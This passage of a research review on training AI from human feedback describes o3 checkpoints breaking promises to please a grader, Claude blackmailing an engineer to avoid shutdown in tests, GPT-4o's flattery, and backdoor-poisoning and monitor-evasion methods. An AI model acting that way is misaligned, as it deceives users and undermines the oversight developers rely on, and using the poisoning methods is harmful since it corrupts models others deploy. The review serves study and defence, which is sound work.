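log [probability with the feedback / probability without it].

If the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.1, the advantage of "+ 1" is about −2.2. If the feedback raises the probability of a closing bracket in that position from 0.08 to 0.85, the bracket's advantage is about +2.4, although the model never wrote it there. The method then trains the model to give these new probabilities without seeing the feedback.

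Unlike Advise, SDPO has no setting for how reliable the teacher is. A comment's influence depends on how much it changes the model's probabilities, so a false but convincing comment could have as much influence as a true one.

#### Gains over a bare score

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems. The feedback included error messages, failed tests and a correct solution if the model had found one in another attempt. SDPO improved a model with 8 billion parameters from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result after the model had generated a quarter as many answers.

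To find out where the gain came from, they averaged the advantages over each answer so that every token in it had the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than the full method. So the model benefited both from the extra information and from having it assigned to particular tokens.

Models did better when trained with both the program's output and their own correct solutions than with either alone. After 60 training steps, they reached 39.9% with only the output, 42.6% with only the solutions and 48.3% with both. A correct solution is closer to a demonstration than to a comment, so these results support combining demonstrations with written feedback more than they support written feedback alone. On science questions and tool use, where the feedback contained only the model's own correct solutions, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO did better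 in biology.

The learner also has to be able to use the feedback. SDPO's lead grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with one small model of 1.5 billion parameters. None of the feedback in these tests came from people. An error message shows which line failed, but a human reviewer may not, so the gain from human comments could well be smaller.

### What the model forgets

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. Hübotter and colleagues compared three methods of training the same model on programming. In one of them, supervised fine-tuning, the model copied successful answers it had written after seeing the feedback.

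| Training | Programming | Following format instructions | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Broad knowledge | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

This comparison tests the channels better than most, because the same model wrote all the answers. Copying slightly beat GRPO on programming, but it had the advantage of error messages, which GRPO did not receive. SDPO used the same feedback as copying and scored 6 points higher, with half as many generated answers for the same number of steps.

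Hübotter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods that learn from the model's current answers, as GRPO and SDPO do, caused less forgetting than copying. Their own table supports this only weakly. Copying lowered scores by 2.1 points on average and GRPO by 1.7, and the model trained by copying was better at following instructions.

A difference could arise because GRPO and SDPO adjust answers the model already tends to give, while a copied example may contain text it would rarely write. *The Path Not Taken* offers an explanation based on the network's weights. Supervised fine-tuning changes the principal weights, roughly those that contribute most to what a layer computes, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes sparse changes that barely disturb this structure.

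### Too much optimisation against a reward model

Any reward model overrates some answers, and training makes those answers more common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of a human teacher to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the large model.

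They measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original one by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. (The KL divergence is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability, and grows as they differ.) The true score, counted from the starting point, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when a program generated n answers and kept the one the proxy rated highest, and

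R(d) = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo it.

Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen for illustration, picking the best of 10 answers raises the true score by 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.05 with about 570,000, even though the proxy's rating of the chosen answer keeps rising.

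Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the result, so the harm depends on the designer's data and computing power as well as on the channel. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, like the one in InstructGPT, worked much like stopping training early and did not raise the maximum true score.

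Gao and colleagues could find the maximum because they had the true score. A developer with human teachers doesn't have that score, and the teachers' judgements may share the flaw, for example when they prefer flattery. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can exploit errors in its reward without representing where the reward comes from. Some models also reason about the grader, the program that scores their answers during training. A model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward is hard to detect, because it behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right things.

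Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives. They started with checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy is less honest than the second, the model is following the grader.

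In earlier trials, a model that learned about only one party's preference tended to attribute it to others too, so it was unclear whose preference was guiding its behavior. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another authority conflicting preferences.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

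| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learning from documents about a grader that rewards task completion changed little, because the late checkpoint had already broken its promise about as often before it learned from any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the model keep its word. Its honesty was fragile, since it depended on what the model had learned about its grader.

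Højmark and colleagues found the same trend for matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did, while its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

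In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker.

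Differences in the variety of training tasks may matter. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A plausible reason is that attention to the grader can help in every task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only with that kind.

#### How an unrewarded habit spreads

A habit can become more common during training even if the reward isn't based on it. Suppose a model is rewarded only for correctness. Half its answers are long and half are short, and 60% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones are correct. If training doubles the weight of each correct answer, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 53%.

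In general, if z measures the trait in each answer (1 for long, 0 for short) and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's weight, the average of z changes by

Cov(w, z) / average of w.

Here that is 0.05 / 1.5, or about 0.033. Biologists know this relation as part of the Price equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derived it for reinforcement learning in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), and its estimates closely matched the changes they observed in language models trained with GRPO. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Attention to the grader could spread the same way long answers do if it tends to occur with higher scores.

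Reading the model's written reasoning isn't a sufficient check. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. An auditor with only the scores and the model's explanations would therefore have an incomplete record.

### What examples teach

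Supervised fine-tuning gives the model no score to exploit, but it can copy the right action in every example and still do the wrong thing in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional tests in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means. In one of them, it can blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples, all written by Claude:

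| Examples | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Good advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

To get the better examples, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules, and deleted them before training. The examples in the second and third rows show the same decision but differ in how fully the answer explains it, and the explanation mattered much more than the decision itself. The comparisons they repeated with 8,000 examples per set gave similar results, so the amount of text doesn't account for the difference.

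Written examples have an advantage over recordings of a robot's route because a written answer can include the reason for a choice, which makes it part demonstration and part advice.

Examples close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, so the test became much less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The advice examples resembled the tests much less, because a person faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. The model trained on them did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

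The quality of the writing was crucial. In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19% instead of 1%. The researchers also tried using the reward model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning to choose among the first kind of example, but the results were worse than with a simpler filter. They think its scores were a poor measure of behaviour in these situations. A flawed reward model can therefore do harm even in supervised fine-tuning if the developer uses it to pick the examples.

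A model's behavior also reflects what it learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous machines. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were about undramatic situations such as difficult conversations.

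Bad examples can carry over just as widely, so poisoned training data can cause harm that doesn't resemble the data. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, cites experiments in which models that had learned to write insecure code also began to behave deceptively and give harmful advice.

### Rewarding good conduct

Reward can also teach behavior that carries over to new situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, along with criteria for grading the answers. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and compared that model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training instead.

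The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good conduct, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code.

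In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models and their own conversations. The result held for gpt-oss-20b but was much weaker for the other models they tried. They suspect that their conversations weren't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

These studies used different models, data and tests, so they don't show that either channel carries over better. Kutasov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They also used their prompts in reinforcement learning, rewarding good behaviour, and report similar effects. In their experiments, the quality of the answers and the variety of the situations seem to have mattered more than the choice between copying and reward. Even adding unneeded tool descriptions to the reinforcement-learning tasks made the model's behaviour on the tests improve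 faster.

A model first trained on good examples may still learn bad behaviour from a later reward. The gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to keep a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

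## Experiments with deliberately corrupted guidance

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts guidance to make a learner misbehave. The attacker can choose which items to corrupt and make the false ones agree with one another. Most of the attacks researchers have tested plant a backdoor. The learner behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wants.

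### Why more data may not help

More labels average out random mistakes but reinforce consistent ones, such as approving every time the learner takes the stairs. If an honest teacher is right 80% of the time, the chance that most labels at a junction are wrong falls from 6% after 5 labels to about 1 in 2,700 after 25. A malicious teacher can give 25 wrong labels at one junction and correct labels at all the others.

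The Advise rule weights each label by the feedback consistency C, which protects against the honest teacher's mistakes but not against the malicious teacher. If a designer checks the malicious teacher's labels at 100 junctions and finds 99 correct, C becomes 0.99. Each label then multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C) = 99, so two approvals give odds of 9,801 to 1 in favour of the stairs. At C = 0.8, they would give only 16 to 1. The teacher's accuracy elsewhere therefore adds weight to the false labels, and correct labels at other junctions don't contradict them.

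*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) makes the same distinction for preferences. Annotators reverse comparisons through error or lack of expertise, while an attacker picks which comparisons to reverse in order to push the learner towards a chosen policy.

### Documents and written examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many corrupted documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents pairing a trigger with gibberish.

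The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Because an attacker needs about the same number of documents however large the dataset is, a percentage is a poor measure of this risk.

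Souly and colleagues also corrupted demonstrations, in the form of fine-tuning examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, probably because the clean examples don't contain the trigger and so give the model no evidence against the backdoor. The number of corrupted examples again mattered most. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

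These were simple backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those planted in the first stage of training survive the later ones.

### When clean examples strengthen the attack

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that hardly worked until the researchers added clean data. In one test, a copy of the model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. With these in its training data, the second copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

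They found the same pattern with other data. The rates below are for inputs with the trigger.

| Corrupted data | Clean data | Effect measured | Corrupted data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | 100,000 number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 outdated bird names | 20,000 current bird names | Answers like a 19th-century person | 8% | 72% |
| Answers that exploit a grading rule | The model's own ordinary answers | Misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
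| 500 mislabelled images of digits | 9,000 correctly labelled images | Misreads other digits as 7 | 10% | 61% |

Longer training doesn't explain the German result, because training on the corrupted lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. The misalignment result is less dramatic. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, and the rates reported for the trained models are the highest each run reached.

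The proposed explanation is that the corrupted examples always combine the same task with the same trigger. The model can attribute the German to either, and training favours the task, which is the more prominent of the two. An ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing number lists, so the German never appears. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simplified statistical model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

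L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂)),

where n₁ is the number of corrupted examples and n₂ the number of clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if both kinds involve the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 corrupted examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, while unrelated ones leave it at 3%.

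The experiments mostly agreed with the formula. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared, but in the misalignment test, general instructions still raised the rate from 7% to 10%. The formula also doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 corrupted lists without any clean ones.

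This doesn't contradict the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Its fine-tuning data always included as many refusals without the trigger as harmful answers with it, so the data already contained the contrast before the researchers added anything else.

### Reversed and invented preferences

Unlike InstructGPT's training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and adjusts the language model itself to fit the comparisons. It treats

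k × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

as the reward for answer y to prompt x, where π₀ is the model before this training and k is a constant. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference probability of 73% requires a reward difference of 1. With k = 1, the preferred answer has to become 2.7 times as likely relative to the rejected one, and with k = 0.1 about 22,000 times. Fitting a false comparison therefore takes a much larger change to the model when k is small.

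Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, confirmed that a smaller k made models easier to corrupt. They reversed some of 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness and added a trigger to those prompts. GPT-4 then rated the answers to triggered prompts from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data:

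| Share of comparisons corrupted | Chosen at random | Chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Corrupting about 212 well-chosen comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, did as much harm as corrupting 4% chosen at random. But to choose them, the attacker needs a version of the model trained on the clean preferences. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models tested.

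Pathmanathan and colleagues corrupted 0.5% of comparisons to attack DPO, and contrast this with the 4% or more that earlier researchers needed against PPO with a reward model. This makes DPO look more vulnerable than the evidence supports, because the 0.5% were selected and the 4% were random. With random comparisons, attacks on either method needed 4 to 5%. The earlier researchers also tried selecting comparisons by their difference in reward, without success, so a separate reward model may offer some protection, though a better selection method might still overcome it.

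The theory in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) suggests the opposite for some attacks. Compared with training through a reward model, DPO tends to stay closer to its starting policy the further the attacker's target is from that policy. Which method is safer therefore depends partly on the attacker's target.

Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Even when they chose influential comparisons to reverse, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to corrupt 25% of the data to match the effect of corrupting 50% at random. Without a trigger, the reversed comparisons compete directly with honest ones about similar prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which also finds that misleading a learner trained on comparisons may require adding many of them.

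#### Differences between models and triggers

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, 3% of the training comparisons favoured answers that mentioned a particular company or political topic when the prompt contained a trigger. Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point for Yi 1.5 9B and by 82 points for Qwen 1.5 14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the largest.

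The choice of trigger mattered just as much. For Llama 3 8B and one company name, changing only the trigger raised the effect from 6 to 97 points.

Fu and colleagues' fitted curve gives only limited support for their conclusion that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can change a model substantially. For the same model and company, corrupting 0.1% of the comparisons would make mentions about 15% more frequent than their starting rate of only 0.06%. Corrupting 3% would make them about 74 times as frequent. The size of the dataset stayed fixed, so the curve can't show whether the share or the number of corrupted comparisons matters.

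A corrupted reward model can also pass its error on to a language model. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), corrupted reward models ranked the attacker's content above the answers people had originally preferred, although their training data never included that comparison. Language models trained on the answers these reward models selected then produced more of the attacker's content.

### False rewards

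An attacker who can change each reward only slightly may be unable to change the best policy. If the limit is δ per step, the attacker can change the total discounted reward of any policy by at most δ / (1 − γ), or 10δ at γ = 0.9. Suppose the corridor is worth 6.56 and the stairs are worth 0. With a limit of 0.32 per step, the attacker can lower the value of the corridor by at most 3.2 and raise the value of the stairs by at most 3.2, which narrows the 6.56 gap by at most 6.4. A learner that finds the best policy under the altered rewards will still take the corridor.

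*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves that an attack can't succeed if the most it can change each reward is below one threshold, and can succeed if that amount is above a second threshold. Under mild conditions, an attack that adapts to the learner's progress needs a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while one that follows a fixed rule needs exponentially many.

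*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions under which reward poisoning can succeed in tasks where rewards and movements between states depend linearly on known features. Some of these tasks resist attacks that corrupt the rewards only a little, even if the learner has no special defence, so the robustness of the reward channel depends partly on the task.

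An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering very few training steps. *SleeperNets* (2024) compared attacks on an agent learning to merge into traffic on a simulated motorway. The new attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with a poisoning budget of 0.25%, roughly the share of training steps the attacker alters. An older attack needed a budget of 2.5% to pass 90%, and it lowered the agent's ordinary score by 11%, a drop that a developer might notice.

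### Changed actions

A malicious override can make a robot undervalue a good action by replacing it with a worse one. Suppose a junction has a corridor worth 6.56, stairs worth 5 and a dead end worth 0, and the attacker wants the robot to take the stairs. Whenever the robot chooses the corridor, the attacker sends it into the dead end. If the software records the action the robot chose, the robot learns that the corridor is worth 0 and takes the stairs from then on. The attacker can't use this method to make the robot prefer the dead end, because no available action is worse than the dead end. If the software records the executed action instead, Q-learning assigns the 0 to the dead end and the attack fails.

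*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces an action poisoning attack and proves that it works without access to the learner's internals. It also notes that the attacker's power is severely limited when there are only a few possible actions. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that attacks that change only actions or only rewards have limits when several agents learn together, and describes an efficient attack that changes both.

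These experiments attacked software agents, so they don't measure how much harm a malicious operator could do to a robot that learns from takeovers. None of the experiments described here corrupted policy advice. The calculation with C shows how a learner could come to follow false advice, but it is not a measurement.

The figures for the other channels do not support a ranking either. Making a model write gibberish, mention a company or steer badly are different goals, and with Llama 3 8B, changing only the trigger made the difference between near failure and near-complete success.

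### Screening and other defences

To find corrupted comparisons, Pathmanathan and colleagues adapted three methods that had worked for images. They looked for unusual internal representations, unusual training gradients, or examples that the model fitted badly. None of these methods found most of the corrupted comparisons. Removing the 10% of comparisons that the model fitted best caught about 60% of the corrupted ones that had been chosen for their influence, but missed most of those chosen at random.

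Reading the data may not help either, since a model learned to answer in German from the number lists even though they contained no German. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Claude wrote training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small model misaligned, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test favoured the attacker because Claude could practise against the monitor, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences.

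Training a model on suspect data and testing the result is a stronger check, but Clarke and colleagues show that it can fail if the developer leaves out the clean examples that will later accompany the data. A test can also miss the corruption if its prompts don't include the trigger. In one of the *PoisonBench* experiments, comparisons labelled 2022 or 2023 were clean and those labelled 2024 or 2025 were corrupted. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts labelled 2020 to 2023, but 27 for 2024 and 32 for 2027, a year that hadn't appeared in training.

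Methods designed for random noise give little protection. One of them, rDPO, assumes that every comparison has the same chance of being reversed. That assumption fails if an attacker reverses only the 5% of comparisons that contain the trigger, because the rate is then 100% for those and 0% for the rest. In a test by Fu and colleagues, rDPO reduced the attack's average effect only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another variant, IPO, reduced it to 22.7, but the model trained with it also changed more on ordinary prompts.

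Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on corrupted text, which gave it a backdoor that made it switch to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the corrupted text, but they draw no general rule from only three such cases.

When Clarke and colleagues deleted the trigger names from all the number lists in the training data, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. They suggest that developers who combine data from several sources remove or standardise features that identify the source, such as templates and tags. They haven't tested this on data where the trigger is unknown, and standardising the format wouldn't remove a trigger that an attacker could make part of the content.

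## Records from deployed systems and later audits

Screening misses some corrupted guidance, and honest guidance can have unintended effects. How much an investigator can later find out about what went wrong depends largely on what the developer recorded at the time.

### What each channel can log

Suppose an inspector wants to know why the parcel robot keeps taking the stairs. A careful designer could have kept these records:

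| Channel | What the log can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Action override | Proposed action, executed action, time, operator | Why the operator stepped in, and whether they were watching the rest of the time |
| Policy advice | The advice, the state, the weight it received, the robot's own preference | The reason for the advice, and where else the robot applied it |
| Reward | The judgement, the items judged, the judge, the robot's version | What the judge liked about an item, and what the reward model took from it |
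| Demonstration | Every state and action in the recording | The alternatives the teacher rejected or didn't know about, and which habits the robot copied |

An entry such as "junction, 14:02:07, proposed left, executed right" shows that an operator stepped in, which the executed action alone would not show. An hour without overrides may only mean that nobody was watching, so the log also needs to record some sign of attention, such as whether the operator had a hand on the controls.

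Advice can leave the clearest record. In the earlier example of the Advise rule, the robot's own experience gave the right turn a probability of 0.30, the teacher's labels gave it 0.94, and the combination was 0.87. An inspector with all three numbers can tell that the robot would usually have turned left without the teacher. The record is this clear because Advise keeps a separate count for every state. In a neural network, advice about one junction also changes what the robot does at others, and the log has no entries for those changes.

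A judgement is hard to interpret unless you know which version of the robot received it, because people's praise depends partly on how well the robot is already doing.

An inspector can replay a demonstration and still not know what the robot learned from it. For example, the same set of corridor routes can fit the rules "avoid stairs", "follow the carpet" and "turn right at every junction" equally well.

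### Approving an agent's commands

By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code used to prompt its user for approval before running a command or changing a file, giving the user a chance to override it. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone is weak evidence of how much attention users pay. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% approved by a user who reads nothing. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder.

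Measuring attention requires planting a mistake. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated.

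Auto mode replaces most prompts with a program that checks each command. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their check would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still misses 11% of such commands.

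Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

Even a complete record of users' answers to permission prompts would omit much of what they allowed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

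#### What an interruption means

Users can also stop Claude while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of Claude's turns to about 9%.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and monitor the work instead. That is plausible, but the increase also has a mechanical reason. Users who have switched off the prompts can no longer object by rejecting a command, so they have to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. The figures don't measure how many mistakes people catch by either method, and the planted-command test covered only prompts.

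Users' reasons for interrupting matter for training on these records. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). But in 7% the user had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the task. If a learner received −1 for every interruption, as RLIF's learner does for takeovers, at least 19% of the penalties would be for something other than a mistake.

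Claude assigned these reasons, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't check them because privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying sessions. Such rules can prevent even a company's own auditors from reading the detailed logs it holds.

Human involvement also seems to be lower on harder work. For agents that other companies had built on Claude, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

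### Takeovers on California's roads

For more than a decade, California has required companies that test self-driving cars there to report each "disengagement", when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives a total of more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The department warns that the disengagement reports are not meant for comparing companies.

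Even the record of a single company is hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, took these figures for the company Nuro from the state's data:

| Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's cars may have become worse, but the totals would look the same if the company had moved its tests to busier streets or told its drivers to step in sooner.

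Suppose two companies test identical cars that would get into trouble once every 5,000 miles. One company's drivers take over only when that happens, while the other's also take over four more times in that distance as a precaution. The first company reports 5,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 1,000, although the second is probably running the safer test.

Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) similarly calls disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things. The rules also exclude private roads, simulations and tests in other states. Companies don't have to report disengagements for cars that run under a deployment permit, so the count can omit a company's most mature service.

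New regulations replace the count with other measures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, along with wider reporting of collisions. In explaining the change, the DMV cites "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations".

The new measures capture more about the vehicle and less about the driver's judgement. A driver might take over early and brake gently because a cyclist looks unsteady. With no hard braking and no system failure, the event need not appear in the records. That is reasonable for tracking safety, but an auditor who wanted to know how people had corrected the cars would lose early takeovers like this one, which are often the most useful entries.

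### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

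OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail later that week. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

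Steps that are harmless on their own can together lead training to favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If both signals have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.70. If the main signal's weight drops to 0.4 and the users' weight rises to 0.6, the scores are 0.70 and 0.72, and training favours flattery. If the main signal's weight had earlier dropped from 0.6 to 0.5, a test at that point would have found nothing wrong.

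#### What the tests missed

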